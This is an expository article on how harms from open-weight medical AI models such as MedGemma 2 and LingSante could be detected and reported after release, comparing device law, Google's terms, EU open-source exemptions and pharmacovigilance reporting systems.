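# Safety monitoring of open medical AI models after release

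## Open medical models and what happens after download

Safety monitoring of open medical AI models means noticing when a model harms patients, identifying the model, and getting the people who run it to correct it or stop using it. Regulators and companies have done this for medicines and medical devices for decades, with the company that sells the product doing much of the work. An open model often has no seller. Its maker publishes it as a file that anyone may copy, change and run without the maker's knowledge. Hospitals, app developers, doctors and patients can already do this with models that interpret X-rays, search health records and answer questions about symptoms.

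### Weights, hubs and derivatives

A trained AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model turns its inputs (a question, an X-ray, a discharge letter) into useful outputs. At two bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion weights fills about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Anyone who has the file can run the model without further contact with its maker. By contrast, the company behind a hosted service such as ChatGPT keeps the weights on its own computers, and every question passes through those computers. The company can read its logs, change the model overnight or switch it off.

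An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, but some definitions of "open" require more. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such models in medicine, contrasts a definition by Seger and co-authors, which requires public training data, code and weights, with one by Kapoor and co-authors, which requires only the weights. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition that requires code, weights and enough detail about the training data for a skilled outsider to rebuild something close to the original. The difference matters when someone investigates a harm, because an investigator with only the weights can rerun the model on the harmed patient's X-ray but can't check whether the training data included similar patients.

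Kapoor and co-authors, as summarised by Alkaeed and colleagues, list five properties that set open models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, no way to withdraw access after release, and weaker monitoring of how people use it. Most of the benefits of open models come from the same properties that make them hard to monitor. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own server doesn't have to send patient data to an outside company, but this also means that no outside company sees the model's mistakes.

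The releaser is the company, university or person that publishes the weights. Most releasers upload them to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models, rather than run their own download sites. Each model usually has a documentation page called a model card. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2 million models.

Many of those models are derivatives, made from other models. The most common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as one hospital's radiology reports. A developer can also merge the weights of two models, compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, or distil it by training a smaller model to imitate its answers. Any of these methods can change how the model behaves with patients, and compression can do so unintentionally.

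Medical models are usually already derived from other models when they reach a hub. Google made the first MedGemma from its general model Gemma 3, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), so a fault in MedGemma could come from the medical training or from the general model. Medical work can also start from a model with no medical label. In a press release of November 2026, Meta described researchers who are independently adapting its general image models to study epilepsy and to analyse cells from patients with rare diseases. That work is investigational, but monitoring only models labelled "medical" would miss it.

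### What is being released

Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026), offers the model to developers who want to build clinical tools for servers or offline devices. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes the model's two sizes in detail. Google designed the larger one for hospital servers and private clouds. It has 25.2 billion weights and uses 3.8 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The smaller one, called E4B, runs on phones, tablets and laptops. A compressed build needs 4 to 5 gigabytes and produces 17 to 22 tokens a second on current high-end phones, which is faster than most people read.

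The main change from earlier versions is that MedGemma 2 can use tools. It retrieves a patient's history by writing database queries, including queries in FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health records. It also writes code to compute clinical scores, and developers run that code in their own systems. Tool use introduces mistakes that are harder to spot. A doctor who pastes text into a model can check its answer against that text, but if the model retrieves the wrong laboratory results and then reasons correctly from them, the answer may look fine. In *MedGemma 2 Brings Tool-Use to Health AI*, a physician's note on the release, Yesil (2026) similarly says that a wrong query or a miscalculated risk score can do more damage than a poor summary.

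The new models score clearly higher than the old ones on benchmarks. The small model answers 82.3% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, against 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). On MedAgentBench, which tests tool use in medical tasks, Faisal reports 86.3% for the large model and 81.3% for the general Gemma model of the same size. But Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed phone build, which is the version a patient is most likely to run, so anyone who ships it has to measure how much accuracy it lost in compression.

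Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, began releasing its LingSante models on 23 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model* that they come from Afu, Ant's health app, which has 150 million users and handles nearly 20 million consultations a day. Ant publishes on Hugging Face under the name inclusionAI and is releasing the family in phases. The flagship has 560 billion weights, according to inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash* model card. Even at one byte per weight, that is more than 500 gigabytes, which a hospital group or company can run but is too large for a patient's phone. A smaller model accepts images as well as text and covers areas including imaging reports, skin disease and diet.

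Both models carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the files. On the card for the smaller one, inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*, Ant calls it "a research model" that "is not a medical device". 第一财经's *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026) reported that the flagship was already running inside Afu on the day Ant released it. Ant operates Afu, so it can examine what went wrong when a patient consults the flagship there, but it cannot do this when a clinic in another country runs the same file.

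OpenMed, a project by the developer Maziyar Panahi, offers more than 1,500 small text models under a permissive licence. It lists iPhones, web browsers and private servers among the places they run. Most either mark every disease, drug or gene that a clinical text mentions, or find names and other personal details so that a hospital can remove them before sharing the text. None of them interacts with patients. Their errors would appear later, as a drug missing from a summary or a name left in a research file, and whoever found one might not know that a model had handled the text.

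### From the releaser to the patient

MedGemma is a useful example because Google tries harder than many releasers to know who downloads its model. To get the files from Hugging Face, a developer has to log in and accept Google's terms. Approval was immediate for the first generation ("Requests are processed immediately", according to Google's *MedGemma model card*), and MedGemma 2 has the same kind of gate. Hugging Face gives the releaser the developer's username and email address. The releaser may ask for more information, but access always goes to an individual user and never to a whole organisation, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models* documentation. The releaser can also see and download the list of everyone with access, and withdraw access from any user, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

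This is the most information Google will have at any point in the chain, and it is essentially a list of email addresses. An address from a free email provider doesn't reveal whether its owner is a student or the head of radiology at a large hospital. Withdrawing access prevents new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies.

Some people use a gated model without registering for it themselves. Companies often keep an internal store of software, and JFrog's *How to download private/gated models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories* explains how such a store can fetch a gated model with a user's access token. If the store then supplies the model to every machine in a hospital network, Google's list of users may include only one engineer. Other people republish the files. The account confamnode, for example, offers MedGemma 1.5 on Hugging Face along with Google's *MedGemma 1.5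 model card*. If confamnode gates its copy, it will receive the users' contact details, because Hugging Face sends them to the owner of the page.

After download, someone alters the model. Google encourages this on its developer page, *MedGemma*, which describes the earlier versions as not yet clinical-grade, explains how to fine-tune them, and tells developers to validate the result for their own use. Developers have published more than 1,000 derivatives of the MedGemma family, according to Faisal. Google can find a derivative if the uploader names the parent model, but not one that a hospital trained on its own records and kept in-house. There is no good estimate of how many in-house versions exist.

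A public derivative can also be hard to follow. *OpenMed PII* is a conversion of OpenMed's privacy models into another file format. Its page credits the original project, but carries the notice "Downloads are not tracked", so Panahi can see that the conversion exists and has no idea whether ten people use it or ten thousand. (Download counts are a poor measure of use even where a hub keeps them.)

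Then a builder turns the model into a tool by adding instructions, a connection to the records system and a user interface. Faisal mentions two such projects. Jacaranda Health, a maternal health organisation, has fine-tuned MedGemma for a text-message service in Tanzania, and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is adapting it for outpatient triage and skin screening. Organisations running large, visible projects like these have reason to tell Google what they are doing, but a small firm that puts the same weights inside a symptom checker does not. The downloaded file does not send Google any usage data either.

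At the end of the chain, a clinician or a patient reads the model's answer. In 2025 Vikas Gaur, a clinician who also works with AI, gave the small MedGemma model a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, and the model described it as normal. InfoQ (2025) reported the result because Gaur had shared it. A test on a single image gives no error rate, but it illustrates how a releaser learns of a failure this far down the chain, through someone who already knows the right answer, notices the mismatch and tells people about it. A doctor who relied on the same output in a clinic would have had no reason to doubt it.

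The project's instructions, OpenMed (2026), describe how to load a model from a local folder without contacting the hub, for machines with no network connection. Once a model runs this way, neither the hub nor the releaser can tell whether anyone is using it or what it gets wrong.

### Four cases of "no deployer"

A deployer is an organisation that puts a model into use under its own authority and can be held to account for that use. People who complain that an open medical model "has no deployer" can mean either that the deployer is not on any register or that no deployer exists. An unregistered deployer can be found and given duties, while someone using a model without a deployer has to be reached in some other way.

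A hospital that runs MedGemma 2 on its own server is clearly a deployer. It has a legal identity, an insurer, and probably an office that collects reports of incidents on the wards. It may still be unregistered, meaning that neither the regulator nor Google knows that the hospital uses the model or which version it has.

An app maker that fine-tunes the model and offers the result to clinics or the public is also a deployer. It may be unregistered unless it has filed with a regulator as the maker of a medical device, and device law determines whether it must. The app's design determines how much the company can see. If the app sends questions to the company's server, the company can record each answer, but if the model runs on the customer's phone, the company knows only what the app sends back.

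When a doctor downloads the small model to a laptop and consults it between patients, the model has no deployer. The doctor still answers to a licensing body for the care of each patient. But no organisation chose the model, tested it on local patients or could withdraw it, and the doctor's employer may not know about it. If the doctor's practice later adopts the model for all its staff, the practice becomes a deployer and is in the same position as the hospital.

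A patient who runs the model on a phone also has no deployer, and no clinician is involved. If the model wrongly labels a mole as harmless, the patient may not be diagnosed until a year later, with nothing in the medical notes to show that a model was used.

Yesil (2026) argues in *Ant Group Open-Sources Afu Medical Models* that open release moves the whole burden of safety, liability and validation onto local healthcare providers. This describes hospitals well, but it is too optimistic for patients who use a model on their phones, because they have no provider to take on that burden.

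### Three systems for comparison

Three existing systems already deal with products that fail after they reach users. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines on sale. It relies heavily on reports of adverse events, meaning harms that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Post-market surveillance does the comparable job for medical devices, which include some software. Open-source software has a looser arrangement, run largely by the volunteers and companies who maintain the code, for reporting security flaws and publishing fixes. Details vary between countries, but the outlines are these:

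| System | Who reports | To whom | What identifies the product | Who can order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Clinicians and patients; the company that holds the licence must report | The national regulator, directly or through the company | Brand name, active ingredient and batch number | The regulator, which can require new warnings or withdraw the licence |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer must report, and in some countries hospitals too; clinicians and patients may | The regulator and the manufacturer | Unique device identifier, model and software version | The regulator, though manufacturers start most recalls themselves |
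| Open-source software | Anyone who finds a flaw | The maintainers, or a body that assigns public numbers to flaws | Package name and version; the public number identifies the flaw | As a rule nobody; maintainers publish a fix and each user decides whether to install it |

Open weights can be copied freely, like open-source software, and can harm people, like medicines and medical devices. People can report problems with a medicine to its licence holder, with a device to its manufacturer, and with open-source software to its maintainer. A hospital or app maker could take reports about its own copy of a model if people knew to contact it. For a copy on a doctor's laptop or a patient's phone, only the releaser or the hub could take reports, and neither can tell that the copy is running.

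## Who answers for a model once its weights are public

Under device law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The party that puts the device on the market under its own name is the manufacturer, who must investigate complaints, report deaths and serious injuries to the regulator, and correct or recall the product if it is unsafe. A product with no intended medical use is not a device, so it has no manufacturer in this sense and nobody has these duties.

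### How intended use makes software a device

US rules let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infer a product's intended use from its labels, advertising, design and distribution. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 relies more on what the manufacturer says in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. An ordinary consumer camera becomes a medical device if its maker advertises it for checking moles for cancer.

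A maker can do a lot to keep a product out of device law by saying that it is not for medical use. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between two makers of equipment for recording brain activity. Brain Products argued that BioSemi's system was a medical device and so needed certification. BioSemi replied that it didn't sell the system for medical use. The court held that equipment for studying a process in the body is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The court was applying an older directive, but under the current regulation a product's classification as a medical device still depends on the manufacturer's intention.

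A general model such as Gemma 4 isn't a medical device, even if doctors consult it. MedGemma is a harder case, because Google trained it for medicine and promotes it for building clinical tools. Faisal reports that Google considers the model a foundation for developers and says clinical tools built on it need a clinician's oversight. On this view, Google is like a company that sells sensors to a heart monitor maker, and the maker answers for the monitor.

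I find this comparison convincing for the version that runs on hospital servers, and less so for the phone version.

Anyone can load MedGemma into a free chat program, show it a photo of a rash and get an opinion, whereas a sensor is of no use to a patient until someone builds a monitor around it. The FDA could cite that design as evidence of a medical use, whatever Google writes on the model card. It is unclear whether a regulator would make that argument against a company that tells developers to validate the model themselves.

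### FDA's rule for software that advises clinicians

FDA regulates devices, not models, so it looks at what a particular piece of software does and for whom. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some medical software from the definition of a device, including some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which products qualify. The software has to meet four criteria:

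1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).
2. It displays or analyses medical information, which can be about one patient or more general, as another firm explains in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).
3. It supports a clinician's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
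4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Critics of FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new version is somewhat looser. For example, FDA no longer plans to enforce device requirements for software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But the four criteria are in the statute, so FDA could not drop them.

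Suppose a hospital uses MedGemma 2 in two tools, one that suggests antibiotics from a patient's notes and one that reads chest X-rays. The X-ray tool fails the first criterion, so it is a device. The antibiotic tool might escape device law, depending mostly on the fourth criterion. Faisal reports that MedGemma 2 can cite passages from PubMed, a database of medical research, or from the hospital's own guidelines. Those citations help a doctor check the medical reasoning, but they wouldn't show whether the model had retrieved the wrong patient's kidney results. The tool would have a stronger case for meeting the fourth criterion if it also displayed the records it retrieved.

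The exclusion covers only advice to clinicians. The FDA says its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, calls decision support for these users "generally device territory". A model is therefore more likely to count as a device when the public uses it to check symptoms than when a doctor uses it in their office.

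### The EU rule and devices that hospitals make

EU law has no equivalent of the four criteria. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose, whether a doctor or a patient reads the answer. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment also needs certification by an outside body before sale. These rules cover free software too if the supplier provides it in the course of a commercial activity. They therefore apply to a company that gives away a diagnostic app to attract customers, but probably not to a student who uploads a fine-tuned model as a hobby.

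Hospitals have an exemption for devices they make and use themselves, in Article 5(5) of the regulation. It spares them certification and most of a manufacturer's other duties, but the device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. The hospital also has to:

- make and use the device under a quality management system, and keep it within the same legal entity;
- justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs;
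- publish a declaration that identifies the device;
- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.

The exemption suits a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records for a rare disease. It suits a tuberculosis tool built on MedGemma less well, because companies already sell certified software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and the hospital would have to explain why none of that software is suitable. A hospital that uploaded its fine-tuned tool to Hugging Face for others to use would probably lose the exemption, since other legal entities could then obtain the tool.

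The exemption requires the hospital to learn from its own incidents but frees it from the regulation's duty to report serious ones to the authorities. Member States can demand further information from the hospital, so what it must disclose varies by country. An investigator can at least find out from the public declaration that the tool exists.

### What Google's terms require

According to Faisal, the weights of MedGemma 2 fall under Google's health AI terms and a separate policy on prohibited uses, not the Apache 2.0 licence that covers Gemma 4. The main contract is the *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024).

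MedGemma's terms cover the weights "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", so they apply to copies that other accounts republish or that a company keeps in its internal store. They also cover derivatives, including new models trained on MedGemma's answers to perform similarly. Using the model counts as acceptance, and anyone who accepts for an employer promises that they have the authority to bind it. A court might hesitate, though, to enforce the terms against a doctor who never saw them.

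**Authorisation.** Anyone who copies or distributes the model must, "when applicable", seek authorisation from the relevant health regulator. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* describes the terms as requiring approval as a medical device for direct use in diagnosis or treatment. The clause is weaker than that, because the user decides whether authorisation is applicable. A hospital that concludes its antibiotic tool meets the FDA's four criteria doesn't have to ask anyone. If the hospital is wrong, it may also breach a clause that bans illegal uses, but Google could act on the breach only if it found out.

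Google's terms forbid using the model in any way that could lead a health regulator to deem Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device. This clause is odd because manufacturer status depends largely on what Google itself says and does. A user could still cause trouble by, for example, selling a "Google diagnosis app", though the terms separately forbid using Google's trademarks. A regulator can still decide that Google is the manufacturer, but the clause then gives Google grounds to act against the user.

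Google can end the agreement if the user breaches it, or if Google reasonably determines that a regulator may consider it a manufacturer because of how the user uses the model, even if the user has done nothing wrong. The user must then stop using the model and delete every copy and derivative. This is the closest the terms come to a recall, but its purpose is to protect Google's legal status. The terms don't list evidence that the model is harming patients as a ground for termination. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, but that is little help when the model is on a machine that never goes online.

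The indemnity clause requires the user to cover Google's costs from claims and regulatory proceedings over injuries that result from their use of the model. If a patient sues Google over an injury caused by a hospital's use of the model, Google can ask the hospital to pay. The duty continues after the agreement ends, so deleting the model doesn't remove it.

The terms don't require users to report harm to Google or anyone else. Users also don't have to keep logs, tell Google that they have started treating patients with the model, or install a corrected version. Google "may update" the models but doesn't promise to warn anyone about a flaw. A drug company's contract with a distributor normally covers how safety reports are passed on. Google could have added a similar clause with little burden on users.

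Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans practising medicine without a licence and making misleading claims of medical expertise. It also lists automated healthcare decisions that affect people's rights or well-being among prohibited uses. This could rule out a tool that triages patients without a clinician, but the item appears under a heading about content intended to mislead, so it is unclear how broadly it applies.

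The MIT licence, which Ant uses for LingSante, has almost none of this. Users must keep the copyright notice and accept the files without any warranty. Apache 2.0 adds rules on patents and on marking changed files. Neither licence mentions health regulators, and neither lets the releaser demand deletion because a regulator might call the releaser a manufacturer. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, classifies Google's terms as "Proprietary Free" in its entry *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use 2024*. That classification matters in the EU, where several laws treat open-source releases differently.

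### EU exemptions for open source

Three recent EU laws contain special rules for open-source software, which lawmakers included to avoid burdening volunteers who share code. None of the three laws requires people who release an ordinary medical model to track harm to patients.

The AI Act of 2024 deals with weights most directly. It separates AI systems, which people use, from the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(12) exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. An AI medical device that needs outside certification is high-risk, so an open licence doesn't exempt a diagnostic app. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The app maker is therefore responsible, much as in device law.

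The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Under either timetable, the rules do not yet bind anyone who supplies a diagnostic tool in December 2026.

For general-purpose models, Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts open-source releasers from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", whose providers must also track and report serious incidents, including deaths. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

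MedGemma 2 is very unlikely to reach the level that triggers the incident duty, about 10^25 training operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. The larger MedGemma 2 model has 3.8 billion active weights, so it would need about 440 trillion tokens to reach that level. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion. LingSante, with 560 billion weights, could come closer. The duty depends on the computing power used to train a model, even though a small model on millions of phones could harm more patients than a huge one in a few hospitals.

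The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, creates the role of "open-source software steward" for organisations, other than the manufacturer, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A typical steward is a foundation that maintains a widely used code library. Stewards will need a cybersecurity policy and will have to cooperate with authorities and, from December 2027, report certain security problems.

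The role of steward doesn't fit Hugging Face or Google well in the case of an open medical model. The Act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code and never mentions weights. Under its preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it. More importantly, the Act is about security, so a steward would have to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but not a model's tendency to miss tuberculosis. The Act also excludes products that fall under the Medical Device Regulation. It does, however, provide a precedent for giving an organisation light duties towards software without treating it as the manufacturer.

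The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for death or injury from a defective product without proving that the maker was negligent. It expressly treats software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems in that category. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

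This exclusion protects some releasers better than others. OpenMed has a good case if Panahi earns nothing from it, since its licence is permissive. Google's case is weak because its terms restrict what users may do and it also offers MedGemma 2 to paying cloud customers. Ant uses a real open-source licence but has a health app to promote, so a court would have to decide whether the release was commercial. There is also some doubt about whether weights alone are a product. The directive's preamble says that information and "mere source code" are not products, but it doesn't specify whether a file of weights counts as one.

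If an app maker builds a free, non-commercial model into a product, a patient injured by that product can claim from the app maker but not from the model's developer. With a commercial model, the patient may be able to claim from both, because makers of defective components are liable too. Google's disclaimer would not block such a claim, since companies can't use a contract to exclude liability to an injured person. Google could then try to recover the money from the app maker under its indemnity clause.

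Google released MedGemma 2 six days before the cut-off, and Ant began its release even earlier. Lawyers could argue over whether a copy downloaded in 2027 reached the market in 2026. Either way, liability helps only patients who know a model was involved, and it doesn't require anyone to report a death to a regulator.

### Gropper's argument that open models are medical literature

Adrian Gropper, a physician and patient privacy advocate, argues that a published open-weight assistant is medical literature, not a device, and that looking for a manufacturer is a mistake. *The Patient Control Imperative* makes this case for MAIA, an assistant that searches and connects a patient's whole medical history. The essay calls MAIA "a published methodology" and argues that, because the weights are open, independent experts can check how the model reasons, and a doctor who adopts it is practising medicine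 on the basis of peer-reviewed work. It concludes that this approach protects patients better than FDA clearance of a black-box product.

The argument builds on the division in US law between FDA, which regulates devices, and the states, which regulate medical practice through licensing, as OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* explains. A doctor who reads about a new dosing formula in a journal can use it without FDA's permission, and publishing the formula doesn't make someone a manufacturer. US courts have treated source code as speech, for example in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about publishing encryption software. Gropper's approach also has a practical advantage, because the treating doctor is usually easy to identify.

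The best argument against treating published weights like a journal article is that a doctor must decide whether an article applies to a patient and work through the formula. An assistant such as MAIA takes in the patient's records and produces the conclusions itself, as diagnostic software does. Congress excluded software like this from device law only under certain conditions, including that the clinician can review the basis for its advice. If publication alone exempted a model, any company could escape regulation by posting its weights online.

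The essay also overstates how much experts can verify. Open weights usefully let them run as many tests as they like, but researchers can still only partly reconstruct why a model called a shadow on a lung harmless. Peer reviewers also assess the model in the paper, while a doctor may be using a compressed version of it.

Gropper's argument is strong for the act of publishing weights, which resembles publishing a paper, but much weaker for a working tool that someone builds from them. Treating the tool as literature would leave monitoring to licensing boards, which investigate one doctor at a time and would struggle to notice that fifty doctors had made the same mistake with the same model. It would also do nothing for patients who use a model without a doctor.

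### Who must report a death

Suppose that a patient dies after an open model misses a serious illness. The duty to report the death depends on who was running the model:

| Who runs the model | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital, on its own server | The hospital, if the tool is a device | Nobody under the in-house exemption, unless national law requires it |
| An app maker | The app maker, if the app is a device | The app maker, if the app is a device |
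| A doctor, on a laptop | Usually nobody | Usually nobody, though some countries require reports from doctors who use devices |
| A patient, on a phone | Nobody | Nobody |

US hospitals have to report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, even if another company made the device. This rule would cover the X-ray tool, but not the antibiotic tool if it met the four criteria. In a 2011 rule on software that transfers and stores data from medical devices, FDA took the position that hospitals that built such systems for themselves could be manufacturers. It would therefore be risky for a hospital to argue that a tool it assembled from a free download was never a device on the market. In the EU, a hospital that fails the conditions of the in-house exemption has to follow the ordinary rules, including those on reporting.

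The app maker is most clearly the manufacturer in both places, because it chose a medical purpose, put its name on the product and offered it to others. However, oversight relies on the app maker to describe its product accurately. A company that markets a symptom checker as "wellness information" may never register or report anything unless a regulator notices the app and challenges the label.

A US doctor who makes a device only for their own patients is exempt from FDA's reporting rules, and a doctor's office doesn't have the reporting duties of a hospital. If the doctor used the laptop to treat a hospital patient, the hospital might have to report the death, but only if it learned about the model. In the EU, the regulation puts the duty on manufacturers, and Member States only have to encourage reports from doctors and patients. Germany also requires professional users of devices to report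 suspected serious incidents. Even there, the doctor could argue that a "research model" with no medical intended purpose isn't a device.

The patient on the phone has no one to hold responsible in either system. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and a general chat program that can load any model has no medical purpose. Google has no duty to report as long as regulators don't consider it a manufacturer. A relative could still send FDA a voluntary report, but the form has a field for the name of the company that makes the device.

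## Collecting reports of harm

Safety monitoring usually starts when someone suspects that a product has harmed a patient and reports it. With medicines, almost anyone can report suspected harm from almost anything a patient has taken, whether or not a company is responsible for it. Device reporting relies far more on manufacturers, so it works badly for a model without one.

### From the bedside to a drug database

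Suppose a woman in Leeds develops jaundice two weeks after starting an antibiotic. She, her doctor, her pharmacist or a relative can report it through the Yellow Card scheme, which the UK set up in 1964 after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Nobody has to prove that the antibiotic caused the jaundice, because the scheme collects reports of suspected side effects. Such a report is called spontaneous because nobody prompted the person to make it.

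Staff at the UK medicines regulator check the report for four elements, which regulators in most countries require for a valid case:

- an identifiable patient, for whom an age, a sex or initials are enough;
- an identifiable reporter;
- at least one suspected medicine;
- a suspected reaction.

If something is missing, they ask the reporter for it. They check for duplicates, since the woman and her doctor may both have reported, and code "jaundice" in MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms. The report then goes to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which pools more than 40 million reports from over 100 countries. Pooling matters most for rare reactions. A reaction that affects one patient in 50,000 might produce only one report in a small country, which is easy to dismiss.

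In the United States, the woman could write to the drug's maker or to FDA. FDA's *MedWatch* programme takes reports from health professionals and the public about medicines, devices, supplements, cosmetics and food. Clinicians and patients report voluntarily, but a company that learns of a serious reaction that isn't on the drug's label must tell FDA within 15 days. Most reports in FDA's drug database come through companies, even though a doctor or patient usually noticed the problem first.

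A report about an open model could pass the same four-part test. Regulators accept drug reports that name only the active ingredient, and "MedGemma" is about as specific as "amoxicillin". But the patient may not be able to name the model. The woman in Leeds knows which tablets she took, but she probably doesn't know what software her doctor consulted before prescribing them.

### How much goes unreported

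Most suspected reactions to medicines never reach a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers typically searched for reactions more intensively, for example by reading hospital records, and then checked how many the ordinary reporting system had received. The median share missing was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where the median share missing was 80%, but not in hospitals.

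These figures come from different drugs, countries and methods, so multiplying a count of reports by 17 would not reliably give the true number. They do show that a system can miss most of the harm even when it has a simple form, a legal basis and decades of publicity.

Reporting inside hospitals isn't much better. CEPR, a Washington think tank, cites a 2012 federal study of Medicare patients (mostly Americans over 65) who were in hospital in October 2008. Doctors reviewed a sample of the patients' records for harmful events. The hospitals' incident reporting systems contained only about 14% of the events the doctors found.

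Doctors who don't report a drug reaction usually say that they lacked time, weren't sure of the cause, or assumed that the regulator already knew about it. All three reasons also apply to harm from AI models. A doctor who used a free model that the hospital never approved has another reason not to report harm, because the report would reveal the unapproved use.

### Products without a licensed maker

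Drug safety systems have long accepted reports on products that no regulator has licensed, such as herbal remedies. In the Yellow Card scheme, a reporter can describe an unlicensed remedy by its ingredients and where it came from. VigiBase can store such a report under the plant's name because its medicines dictionary also covers herbal products.

Reports filed under a plant's name can lead to action even when dozens of small companies sell the plant. In January 2003, the UK banned kava, a Pacific root that people take for anxiety, in unlicensed remedies after regulators in several countries received reports of liver damage. The ban applied to the ingredient, so officials didn't have to find every seller first.

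Dietary supplements don't need FDA approval before sale in the United States, but a 2006 Act requires the company named on the label to report serious adverse events to FDA within 15 working days. The company therefore has a reporting duty without needing a licence, which is roughly the arrangement missing for releasers of open models.

Herbal reporting suits open models better than the rest of the drug system does, because reports are filed by product name and don't have to identify the maker. A regulator could file a report under "MedGemma" as it files one under "kava", but the name may not identify exactly what was used. Two bottles labelled kava may hold different extracts, and two files called MedGemma may behave differently because someone has fine-tuned or compressed one of them. An investigator can send leftover kava capsules to a laboratory, but a doctor who has since updated or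 deleted the model may no longer have a copy to test.

### Device reports and their deadlines

US device reporting rests on a regulation known as 21 CFR Part 803. It requires reports from manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres but not ordinary doctors' offices. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* is the public collection of these reports, and its introduction explains who must send what. With the deadlines added, the duties are:

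| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions | The manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Deaths | FDA, and the manufacturer if known | 10 working days |
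| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Clinician or patient | Any suspected problem | FDA or the manufacturer | None, because these reports are voluntary |

The hospital rows are the useful ones for open models, because a hospital that doesn't know who made a device must still send its report to FDA.

The malfunction category is less helpful. A device malfunctions when it fails to perform as intended, so someone must have said what it should do. A maker that promises its app will detect tuberculosis has set a standard the app can fail to meet. But nobody has promised any particular accuracy for a general-purpose model downloaded to a laptop, so its wrong answers may not count as malfunctions.

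Manufacturers in the EU must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. They must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents and write periodic safety reports on all but the lowest-risk devices. The duty to report a rise suits AI well because many faults in a model appear only as a higher rate of ordinary errors, but the manufacturer needs enough data to calculate that rate.

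Both systems depend almost entirely on the manufacturer. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Open release often removes the manufacturer, leaving only the sources that have supplied less than 5% of the reports.

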